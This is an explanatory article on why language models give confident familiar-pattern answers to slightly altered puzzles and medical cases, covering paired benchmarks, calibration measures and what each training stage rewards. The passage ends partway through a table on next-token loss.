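# Why training can leave language models overconfident in familiar patterns, and how to trace the cause

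## The failure, and the stages of training that might cause it

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large collections of text, in which famous puzzles and stock dilemmas appear many times, usually with their answers. This helps a model answer those questions, but when a changed detail makes the usual answer wrong, the model sometimes gives that answer anyway and sounds sure of it.

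The "Surgeon's Dilemma" is a good example. In the version that circulated in the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident, the boy arrives at the hospital, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, but people who assume that surgeons are men often miss this. Shelly Soffer, Vera Sorin, Girish Nadkarni and Eyal Klang altered the puzzle for a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025. Their version states that the boy's father is the surgeon, so there is nothing to solve. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system whose medical school led the study.

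The team gave several commercial models a mixture of lateral-thinking puzzles and lightly altered cases from medical ethics. One case was based on the old dilemma of religious parents who refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the altered version the parents have already consented, but many models still recommended overriding the refusal. This is the more worrying result because a clinician might really ask such a question. Mount Sinai's account refers only to "some" and "many" models, without names or error rates, so it shows that the failure happens but gives little indication of how often. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models without extended reasoning and found that they averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles and 50.7% on altered ones, although Gemini 3.1 Pro still got about 91% of the altered ones right.

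A *template* is a stock answer or solution method that a model has learned to attach to a recognisable kind of prompt. An *altered twin* is a familiar prompt with a small edit that changes the correct answer. A *familiar-pattern error* is a wrong answer that would be correct for the well-known problem the prompt resembles. A *shortcut* is a cue or rule that gives right answers on the training data without the reasoning the task calls for. For example, answering "mother" whenever a prompt mentions a surgeon who cannot operate on a son is a shortcut that works on the original riddle but can fail on an edited version.

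### Wrong template, overconfidence, missing knowledge

Three faults are easy to confuse. A model can pick the wrong template, be too confident in the template it picked, or lack the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

A transcript that the GitHub user simonw (2025) posted in May 2025 helps to distinguish them. In the one-sentence prompt, "the emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" says that he cannot operate on his son, and the user asks how this is possible. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the developer Anthropic, replied that the boy most likely had two fathers, the surgeon and the man who died in the crash. The crash and the dead man come from the original puzzle and appear nowhere in the prompt. The model's answer did reflect the edit, since it dropped "mother" and remarked that this surgeon was male, but it still treated the sentence as a contradiction that needed a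 clever solution. So a template can be a whole approach to a problem, and a model can follow it even when its answer takes the changed words into account.

The model may have had the knowledge it needed to answer correctly. When the user then asked why the surgeon couldn't just be the boy's dad, Sonnet 4 agreed at once and explained why surgeons avoid operating on their own children. This is weak evidence, since the question gave the answer away and chatbots often agree with users. A second conversation provides slightly stronger evidence. Anthropic's standing instructions to Claude, quoted in *Claude's System Prompt* (2025), were to repeat every premise of a classic puzzle word for word in case the puzzle was a new variant, which suggests that Anthropic knew of the problem. When simonw (2025) gave Sonnet 4 this instruction with the same puzzle, the model quoted the sentence in full and pointed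 out the modification, but again answered that the boy had two fathers. It replied that there was no riddle to solve only after three hints, the last of which was to think step by step. None of the hints contained the answer, so the model must have already had the knowledge it needed. However, the hints did tell it that its earlier answers were wrong, and this is one run of one model.

*BrainBench* (2026) makes the same argument from a larger set of brainteasers. Models averaged 40% in a category where the destination is close enough that walking seems sensible, but an object has to come along, such as a car that needs to be washed. The paper attributes this to a failure to use knowledge in context, arguing that models "know" a car has to be present to be washed. That is probably right, but it is an interpretation of the scores. To check it directly, researchers could ask the model separately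 whether a car must be at the car wash, and count a familiar-pattern error only when it answers yes and still recommends walking.

Confidence has to be measured separately from accuracy. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. *Overconfidence* is confidence that exceeds accuracy on the same questions. If a model averages 90% confidence on a hundred altered twins and gets fifty right, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. An assured tone doesn't establish overconfidence. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) describes models that "confidently" reproduce memorised solutions to altered puzzles, but the figures it reports for this are accuracies (59.7% for OpenAI's o3 on 149 puzzles, 29.5% for GPT-4o). In the transcripts above, Sonnet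 4 hedged its wrong answer by listing several possible explanations and calling one of them the most likely.

The distinction matters for tracing the cause because the faults may come from different stages of training. One stage could teach the model to associate surgeon stories with the answer "mother", and a later one could lead it to state a 60% guess as fact. A researcher who measures only accuracy would miss the later change.

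People make this kind of error too. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins reported that subjects who had solved five water-jar problems with one formula (fill jar B, then pour off jar A once and jar C twice) kept using it on problems they could have solved by adding A and C. They also often failed a problem on which the formula did not work. This is called the *Einstellung effect*.

The parallel with models is looser than it looks, because Luchins's subjects had learned their habit only minutes earlier, while a model brings its templates from training. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, came closer to Luchins's experiment by putting worked sums of one type into the prompt before sums of another. The examples changed how many sums three models got right, but not how many steps the models took on the sums they solved. The test used only twelve sums,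 so it is weak evidence either way.

### What each stage of training rewards

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. *Next-token training* takes existing text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token which actually comes next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training lowers is the loss:

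loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave that token 0.01, so confident misses add a lot to the loss. The loss measures how well the model's predictions match the text, whether or not the text is true. Training on a large corpus in this way produces a *base model*, which continues documents well but may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

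Everything that follows is *post-training*. Developers combine and repeat its stages in different ways, so the order below is only typical.

*Supervised fine-tuning* uses the same loss on different text. The model trains on prompts paired with responses that people, or other models, have written as examples of good behaviour, and usually only the response tokens count towards the loss. This stage rewards imitating the example responses, so if the person who wrote one overlooked an edit in the prompt, the model learns to overlook it as well.

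*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) replaces imitation with a score. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to their choices. It gives each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and the fitting makes σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) match the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂, where σ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then writes responses of its own, and training shifts its weights to raise the average of

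r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

In this expression, π is the model under training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before the stage began, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from that copy. RLHF therefore rewards whatever the reward model predicts people will like. It rewards correctness only to the extent that people noticed it and the reward model learned from them to score it higher.

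*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) starts from the same kind of comparisons and the same objective, but does without a separate reward model. For each pair it lowers

−log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

where y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. In words, the preferred response has to gain probability relative to the rejected one, compared with where both stood in the frozen copy. In its basic form DPO works from a fixed set of pairs, so the model never gets a score for anything it writes during training. In RLHF it does.

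*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. The model writes out its working and a final answer, and the checker typically returns 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the whole successful response more likely, including the working. In the basic version, the checker doesn't grade the steps, so a correct derivation gets the same reward as an answer the model recalled and happened to get right. The reward is also the same whether the model expressed a right answer with hesitation or certainty.

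Any of these stages could in principle create a familiar-pattern error or strengthen an existing one. We can work out from the formulas what each stage pushes a model towards, but not what a particular model learned from it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers or more, and keeps one such vector for every position in the text. Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. It passes through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen, and each layer contains two parts that read the vector and add something to it:

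x ← x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

(Real models also rescale the vector, and some arrange the two parts a little differently.) *Attention* moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds in a mixture of information from their vectors in proportion to the weights. This is how the vector at the end of the surgeon puzzle can contain the fact, stated many words earlier, that the surgeon is the father. An *MLP block* (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

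Since every part adds to the same vector, an investigator can estimate how far a given attention or MLP block pushed the output towards "mother" and away from "father". This push can go wrong in at least two ways. Attention may never carry the edit to the place where the model forms its answer, or it may carry the edit there but the template's contribution may outweigh it. Sonnet 4 quoted the changed words and still answered wrongly, which fits the second explanation better, but a transcript isn't enough to tell, because a model can copy a phrase without using it.

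### What an investigator has to establish, and in what order

A single wrong answer to an altered puzzle might be due to chance in sampling, or the model may have treated the odd wording as a mistake and answered the question the user seemed to mean. To establish whether the failure is real, an investigator needs to run many familiar prompts and their altered versions repeatedly, check separately that the model has the relevant knowledge, and measure its confidence on the same questions.

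To find which stage produced the failure, researchers can give the same questions to a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved before and after each stage. If the error rate jumps between two checkpoints, that suggests the training in between caused the failure. To show that a particular ingredient of that stage was responsible, they have to run the stage again without it.

A base model's corpus can run to trillions of tokens, so it helps to know which stage of training caused the failure before searching for the data responsible. Counting how often the surgeon puzzle appears in the corpus can show a correlation. To test whether those passages caused the failure, researchers can remove them, or add altered versions, and train the model again.

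By now the investigator has pairs of prompts, one that the model reliably answers correctly and one that it reliably gets wrong, and can use them to look for the internal mechanism behind the error. One method is *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another to see which of them change the output. If a value copied from a run that ended in "father" changes another run's answer from "mother" to "father", it carries something that matters to the error. To find where in training it came from, the investigator still has to examine the checkpoints and the data.

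## Testing whether the model answers the question or the pattern

When a model answers "mother" to the original surgeon puzzle, it may have worked the answer out or recalled it. To find out, researchers ask a second question that looks almost the same but has a different answer. The model will change its answer if it follows the new wording, but will tend to repeat "mother" if it relies on the resemblance to the original.

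The investigator starts with a familiar prompt, makes the smallest edit that changes the correct answer, and asks people to confirm that the correct answer has changed. The investigator then gives the model both prompts many times and scores the answers as a pair. They also test whether the model has memorised the original prompt, and record how confident it is in its answers to each prompt. Few published tests include all of these steps, and the missing steps limit what we can conclude.

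### Writing a pair and checking it with people

The edit has to be small because any other difference between the two prompts could also explain a difference in the answers. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own first attempt. They studied questions like one that spread on social media in February 2026, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. For HOB, a 500-prompt test, they removed this hidden constraint by rewriting the prompt, for example so that the person only wants a gift card from the car wash. The rewrites differed in length from the originals by about ten words on average, so a model could have reacted to something other than the constraint.

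The team then built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in which the two versions differ in length by at most two words. In one, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp". A couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp isn't, so the sensible choice reverses. Only 4 of 100 HOB rewrites would have met the CORE-100 standard.

Five raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios for CORE-100. A scenario was kept only if at least four raters chose the same action for each version and two other people, comparing the versions side by side, agreed that only the intended fact had changed. These checks removed some bad questions, including one that assumed a jewellery shop can't replace a watch battery. Many can, so a model that recommended the jeweller would have been marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

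Li and colleagues also finalized each batch of scenarios before showing it to any model. Otherwise, researchers may end up keeping the questions that models happen to fail. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, for instance, reworded some of their altered puzzles after reading models' answers. They had a good reason, to remove unintended solutions, but the rewording makes their error rates harder to interpret.

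Investigators need to give the model each prompt several times and record which wrong answers it gives, as well as how often it is wrong. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem about ten people at a round table, three of whom are chosen at random. The original version asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the problem asks for the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. That is 1/36, because the second presenter has to be in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, answered 1/12 to the altered version in the published example. When the team asked it 20 times, it was right ten times, and only three of its ten mistakes came from falling back on the original condition.

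Automatic grading can add its own errors. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade answers to CORE-100 and gave it the same notes about the hidden constraint for both versions of a scenario. With those notes, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, its grades matched the recorded choices in all 480 cases.

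### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues paired each of 30 riddles with an altered version. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The team gave each of nine models every riddle and every altered version ten times. They also tested 100 adults, who each answered three riddles and three altered versions.

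The models scored 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the twins, while people scored 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the twins. The human results rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the twins were just harder questions. In 90.8% of their errors on the twins, the models answered as if there were a trick when a literal answer was enough.

To test for memorisation, the team gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Across all nine models, those that reproduced more riddles also solved more.

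Across individual riddles, the more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve its edited twin. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the riddle and by 0.76 on the twin. If the model started with a 50% chance on each, its accuracy would rise to about 59% on the riddle and fall to about 43% on the twin. We would expect this pattern if recall caused the errors, but it is still a correlation. The riddles that models know best may differ in other ways too, such as how easy it is to overlook the edit.

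A model can memorise a riddle and still solve its twin. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled equally many riddles and solved them almost equally well (an estimated 98.8% and 97.8%). But Opus 4.6 solved only 30.1% of the twins, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 91.1%. The number of riddles they had memorised doesn't explain this difference.

None of the models used extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its working at length before it answers, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The study therefore measures only what models do when they answer more or less immediately. The same models might do much better if they could reason at length first.

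### Why accuracy on the trap questions misleads

Testing a model only on questions designed to catch it out can't show why it gets them right. A model may answer "drive" to the car-wash question because the car has to be there, or because it tends to choose driving whether or not the car is needed.

Li and colleagues showed this by varying the distance. They gave seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) the car-wash question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a comparison they asked about going to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. The models didn't write anything. The team added the word "Final:" after the prompt and read off the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers, then computed

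s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model favours walking. The car-wash score fell as distance increased in all seven models, much as the coffee-shop score did (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97). If the need for the car had settled the choice, distance would have made no difference and the car-wash score would have stayed below zero throughout. For Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, the score at 10 metres was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. It first preferred driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and 2 kilometres for the car wash. The need for the car made this model more inclined to drive but did not decide its answer.

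One of the seven, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving on all six phrasings of the car-wash question. This isn't good evidence that it alone understood the problem, because its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only 0.9. It barely preferred walking even when there was no reason to take the car, so a small shift towards driving was enough to change its answer. Its car-wash score also fell with distance, like those of the other models.

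CORE-100 turns this into a measure that works for any model, including those that only return text. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the option that respects the constraint when the constraint is active, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same option when the constraint has been removed. *Selectivity* is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constraint-respecting option in 100% of samples when it was needed and in 18% when it wasn't, so its selectivity is S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. A model that always chose this option would also get 100% on the trap questions, but its selectivity would be 1 − 1 = 0. The same formula works for riddles, where p_A is the probability of answering "mother" to the original surgeon puzzle and p_R is the probability of giving the same answer to the twin.

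| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| A model that always picks the constraint-respecting option | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The human figures are somewhat flattering, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep.

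We can work out how far the trap questions mislead. Accuracy over both versions is ½(p_A + 1 − p_R), so trap accuracy exceeds it by

p_A − ½(p_A + 1 − p_R) = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)]

Trap accuracy overstates a model's performance when the model applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones, as all ten models in CORE-100 did. It does so by half the difference between those two error rates. The models also ranked differently on the two measures, with Opus 4.6 first on the trap questions and fourth on the pairs.

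These results suggest that models don't always fall for the obvious answer. Opus 4.6 usually chose the constraint-respecting option in both versions of 19 of the 100 scenarios, and it didn't usually miss the constraint in any scenario. This may be because models have learned a second template, in which a simple-looking practical question is probably a trick. This is conjecture, but the car-wash question had been circulating for months when the team collected its data in July 2026, and Li and colleagues warn that contamination may have raised scores on the trap questions.

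The original failure also persisted in some models. When something had to be physically present at the destination, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of samples and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. HOB shows the same weakness across 14 models, which averaged 61.5% on trap questions of this kind and between 82% and 93% on the other kinds, such as those where a shop doesn't offer the service needed.

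Testing both versions also changes which remedies seem to work. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, telling them to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model improved selectivity by more than chance would explain, and the gain was 0.04. On HOB, the prompt to list conditions had raised the share of questions GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, however, the same prompt made GPT-5.4 more often apply constraints that weren't present, and its selectivity fell by 0.04. HOB and CORE-100 also differ in format and scoring, so we can't attribute the different results to pairing alone. But a prompt that makes a model more cautious about everything will seem to work if it is tested only on questions where caution is right.

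### What other tests change

Other researchers have built pairs from logic puzzles, mathematics problems and medical cases. The results depend heavily on how the edit changes the problem.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? The answer is no, and the proof takes some thought. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. All ten models did worse on the edited puzzles than on the originals. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 87.6% to 74.2% for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model.

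The study's most useful test is a third version of 64 of the puzzles, which keeps the twin's logic but changes the story. The chameleons, for example, become football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on the reworded version than on the twin, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52%. This is good evidence that many of the errors came from the twin's resemblance to a famous puzzle. The effect was small for o3, which scored 73% on these 64 originals, 75% on their twins and 80% on the reworded versions.

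Malek and colleagues also read the solutions. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes" to the altered chameleon puzzle, but only after starting the impossibility proof for the original and finding that the proof no longer ruled anything out. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off. So a model can follow a template and still be right, and checking only final answers will miss some of the template's influence.

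Phantom Recall, a puzzle set by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, changes numbers, conditions and other details in 25 puzzles to produce 149 variants with new answers. The team compared models that reason at length with models that don't. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 got wrong. The gap was smaller for Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 variants that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 25 that Claude Sonnet 4 got wrong. This suggests that reasoning helps, but the models in each comparison differ in more than whether they reason. A cleaner test would run one model on the same pairs of original and changed puzzles with reasoning switched on and off.

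For MATH-Perturb, Huang and colleagues wrote two variants of each of 279 competition problems. The simple variant changes the answer but can be solved the same way, while the hard variant needs a different method. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple variants and 78.5% on the hard ones. Its score on the simple variants shows that it hadn't just memorised the answers. But the hard variants are also more difficult, so we can't attribute the whole drop to reliance on familiar patterns. After reading 20 errors, the team estimated that about 40% of o1-mini's mistakes involved the original problem's assumptions or method.

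Medical cases are closer to how people use language models. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The two cases in each pair share most of the patient's story but differ in the findings that distinguish one disease from another, so the correct diagnosis changes to a competing disease. Language models wrote and screened the altered cases. Four physicians then checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1%.

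Chen and colleagues count only cases in which the model diagnosed the original correctly. Their *bias trap rate* is the share of these in which it gives the twin the same diagnosis. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 originals right. On the twins of those 80, it repeats the old diagnosis 20 times and makes some other mistake 10 times. Its bias trap rate is 20/80, or 25%. The rate comes very close to counting familiar-pattern errors because it leaves out the ten unrelated mistakes. But it doesn't show that the model could recognise the competing disease. To test that, an investigator would need something like the reworded puzzles, such as a typical case of the competing disease that doesn't resemble the original patient.

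The team also examined GPT-5's errors. In over 35% of them, the model ignored the changed findings entirely. In the rest, it mentioned the findings but still reached the wrong diagnosis, often after analyzing them too little or explaining them away. A model's written reasoning is only a rough guide to what happens inside it, but these results suggest that a model can fail on a twin in more than one way.

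MATH-Perturb tested models from early 2025 or before, and the chameleon study tested models from 2025 at the latest, so their error rates describe older models. CORE-100 is the most recent of these tests and used model versions from July 2026 with each provider's default reasoning settings. DeepSeek V4 Pro had slightly higher selectivity than the human raters, so paired errors of this kind are not a fixed property of language models. Li and colleagues didn't vary how long the models reasoned, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors more reasoning would remove.

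### Ambiguous twins and suspected typing errors

Some of these "errors" are reasonable answers to badly written questions. In one Phantom Recall variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The official answer is that the dog is bald. Only answers that matched the official one counted as correct, so a model that said the river was frozen would be marked wrong even if its explanation was plausible. The team rewrote 43 open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers, and the new version of this one asks which of the two explanations is more likely.

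A small further change to an edited riddle can give it a clearly correct answer. An old riddle offers a choice between a room on fire, a room with an assassin, and a room with lions that haven't eaten for three years. The room with the lions is safe because they must have starved. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed three years to three days but left the other two rooms deadly. One model chose the lions and explained that after three days they would probably be dead. The explanation seems to be left over from the original riddle, but the choice is hard to fault when the other rooms are also deadly. Fascendini and colleagues made the same change and also replaced the fire with "a room of nothing", so one room is clearly safe and choosing the lions is a mistake.

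Fascendini and colleagues found that some of their riddles and twins had more than one good answer. They had planned to accept only the official answers, but in the main results they also accepted others that made logical sense. People's accuracy on the twins was 80.5% when these other answers counted and 77.4% when only the official ones did, and the difference between people and models remained under both rules. Ambiguity therefore doesn't explain their main result, although it could still cause errors on particular questions.

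The second complaint is that a reader who recognises the original may take the edit for a typing error and answer the question that the writer probably meant. This can also happen, as a variant of a well-known puzzle shows. In the original, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the Phantom Recall variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. One response included a note interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Many people would probably read it the same way because the wording is so odd.

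The reworded puzzles don't show whether a model is following the familiar pattern or correcting what it takes for a typing error. A model that silently corrects supposed errors would also do better once the story has changed, because it can suspect an error only if it recognizes the original. Checking whether the model noticed the edit helps more. Claude Sonnet 4 quoted the altered surgeon puzzle in full, remarked on the modification, and still gave a wrong answer, which is hard to explain as correcting a typing error.

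The better remedy is to write twins that don't look as if they need correcting, such as a request to move a lamp or a case about a patient with slightly different symptoms. Investigators can also add a sentence confirming the edit, but they then need a control, since any extra sentence might make a model read more carefully. CORE-100 includes such a control. One version of its couch scenario adds that the couch is far too heavy to carry, and another adds a remark of the same length about its grey fabric cover. Across 97 scenarios with such pairs, stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant remark did. It made little difference for models that already rarely missed the constraint.

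If a model suspects a mistake in the question, it should tell the user. Silently answering a different question fails the user whatever the reason, but the reason matters for tracing the cause, because a habit of correcting people's mistakes could come from different training data than a memorised riddle.

### Three ways to measure confidence

All the results so far concern which answer a model gives. To find out whether it is overconfident, researchers also need to measure its confidence. They can do this by using the probabilities of its tokens, counting how often it repeats an answer, or prompting it for a confidence estimate.

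*Token probability* is the most direct measure. The score s from the distance experiment converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s) for walking relative to driving. On the car-wash question at 100 metres, the six models that got it wrong had average scores from 2.2 to 13.8, which correspond to probabilities of about 90% to 99.9999%. Because this is one question in six phrasings, it can't establish how well calibrated the models are in general, but it does show that a model can put almost all its probability on a wrong answer that fits a familiar pattern.

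Token probabilities are easy to interpret when the answer is one of two words. In free text, a model can spread its probability over many wordings of the same answer, so a low probability for each wording doesn't mean the model is unsure. After extended reasoning, the probability of an answer mostly reflects what the model has already written. For example, once a model has written out an argument for "walk", the word "walk" is very likely to follow. Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities.

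*Agreement between samples* can be measured from the model's text output alone. The researcher asks the same question repeatedly and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer. If 14 of 20 answers are "mother", the confidence is 70%. We can work out this figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from totals that Li and colleagues published for another purpose. In the constraint-free versions, the model was right in all seven samples for 81 scenarios. In the other 19, it made the same wrong choice about 97% of the time. Its average agreement was therefore over 99%, against an accuracy of 82%, a gap of about 18 points. On the trap questions, both figures were 100%.

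By this measure, the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The exact figure depends on the sampling temperature. The researchers used 0.7, which makes a model pick its most likely tokens more often than their raw probabilities imply. A lower temperature raises agreement without changing what the model has learned, so comparisons between models or checkpoints need the same temperature.

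*Stated confidence* is the answer a model gives, usually as a percentage, when someone asks how sure it is. It can be measured for long answers and for any chatbot, and it is the kind of confidence users see. But the percentage is also generated text, so a model may write "95%" because people tend to answer such questions that way, regardless of its token probabilities.

For any of these measures, researchers should report the originals and the twins separately. Here is an invented example. A model states 95% confidence on every question, and gets 9 of 10 originals and 4 of 10 twins right. It is overconfident by 5 points on the originals and by 55 points on the twins. If we pool the questions, it has 13 of 20 right, or 65%, and the gap is 30 points. That figure describes neither group, and it would change if the test contained more twins. It would also suggest a model that is too sure of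 itself in general, when nearly all of the problem lies with the twins. (Ten questions are far too few in practice. With 4 of 10 right, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.)

Researchers should also check whether confidence changes between each original and its twin. If the model in the example had stated 95% confidence on the originals and 70% on the twins, it would still be overconfident on the twins by 30 points. But the drop would suggest that it had registered the edit in some way, even though its answers didn't reflect it, whereas stating 95% on both would give no such sign.

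Disagreement between the three measures can help trace the cause. If a model's samples split 60 to 40 but it always states 95%, its stated confidence is higher than its samples support, and the investigator should look for training that affected how it talks about confidence. If its token probabilities and sample agreement are also near 95%, the template already dominates before the model states its confidence. Stated confidence is harder to compare across checkpoints, because a base model may not reply sensibly when asked how confident it is. Researchers who have the weights can instead compare the probabilities of a fixed set of answers at every stage of training, as long as they keep the wording of the prompt the same.

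## What next-token training rewards

The earliest checkpoint in any such comparison is the base model. Before testing it, an investigator should know what behavior to expect from next-token training, and much of that behavior can be predicted from the loss.

### Matching the frequencies of the corpus

Suppose that the same context, meaning all the tokens so far, occurs many times in a corpus. Let q(y) be the share of those occurrences in which the next token is y, and let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to y. The model's average loss over these occurrences is the *cross-entropy*:

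L = −Σ q(y) log p(y)

We can split it into two parts:

L = −Σ q(y) log q(y) + Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

The first part depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The second part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies, and it is never below zero. To see why, note that log z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Summing over the tokens that do occur in this context,

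Σ q(y) log [p(y) / q(y)] ≤ Σ q(y) [p(y) / q(y) − 1] = Σ p(y) − Σ q(y) ≤ 0

and the left-hand side is the second part with its sign reversed. The loss is therefore lowest when p(y) = q(y) for every token, which means that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus.

Suppose a phrase in the corpus is followed by "mother" 90% of the time and "father" 10%. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the loss rises to 0.47. So next-token training penalises a model for being more confident than the corpus warrants. But the loss is measured against what people wrote, including their mistakes.

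The derivation also assumes that a context repeats exactly, and long ones almost never do. A model has to apply what it learned from one wording to others, and the formula doesn't specify which differences in wording matter. Familiar-pattern errors can occur when the model misses a difference that matters.

### Ten exceptions among ten thousand puzzles

Suppose a hypothetical corpus contains the surgeon puzzle 10,000 times with the answer "mother" and ten times in an altered form with the answer "father". (Getting real counts requires searching an actual corpus, as a later section describes.) If each answer is a single token, a model that took the alteration into account could predict every answer with certainty and have a loss of zero.

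Now take a model that responds to the surgeon, the son and the operation, but not to the edit. It has to give "mother" the same probability p in all 10,010 cases, so its total loss is

−10,000 log p − 10 log (1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 10,000/10,010, or about 99.9%. The loss is then 0.001 nats on each usual case and 6.9 on each altered one, averaging 0.008.

This model is perfectly calibrated on the mixture of puzzles it learned from. It is 99.9% confident and right 99.9% of the time. It is just as confident on the ten altered puzzles, but it gets all of them wrong. On a test of 100 originals and 100 altered twins, it would score 50% and look overconfident by about 50 points.

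Training might leave the model like this because the pushes from the two kinds of puzzle cancel. Training lowers the loss by following its slope downward. For the score that the model converts into the probability p of "mother", the slope is p − 1 when "mother" is the right answer and p when it isn't. Each usual case therefore pushes the score up by about 0.001, and each altered case pushes it down by about 0.999. Ten thousand usual cases push it up by a total of about 9.99, and ten altered cases push it down by the same amount. A weight that responds to both kinds of puzzle in the same way therefore gets no net push.

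The ten altered cases alone update a weight that responds only to the edit, and nothing cancels those updates. The model can therefore still learn the exception, but doing so would reduce the total loss by only 79 nats. If the average loss is 2 nats per token, that equals the loss on about 40 tokens of ordinary text, in a corpus that may contain trillions.

More exceptions would raise the reward:

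| Altered copies | Confidence in "mother" | Average loss (nats) | Total that using the edit would save (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.008 | 79 |
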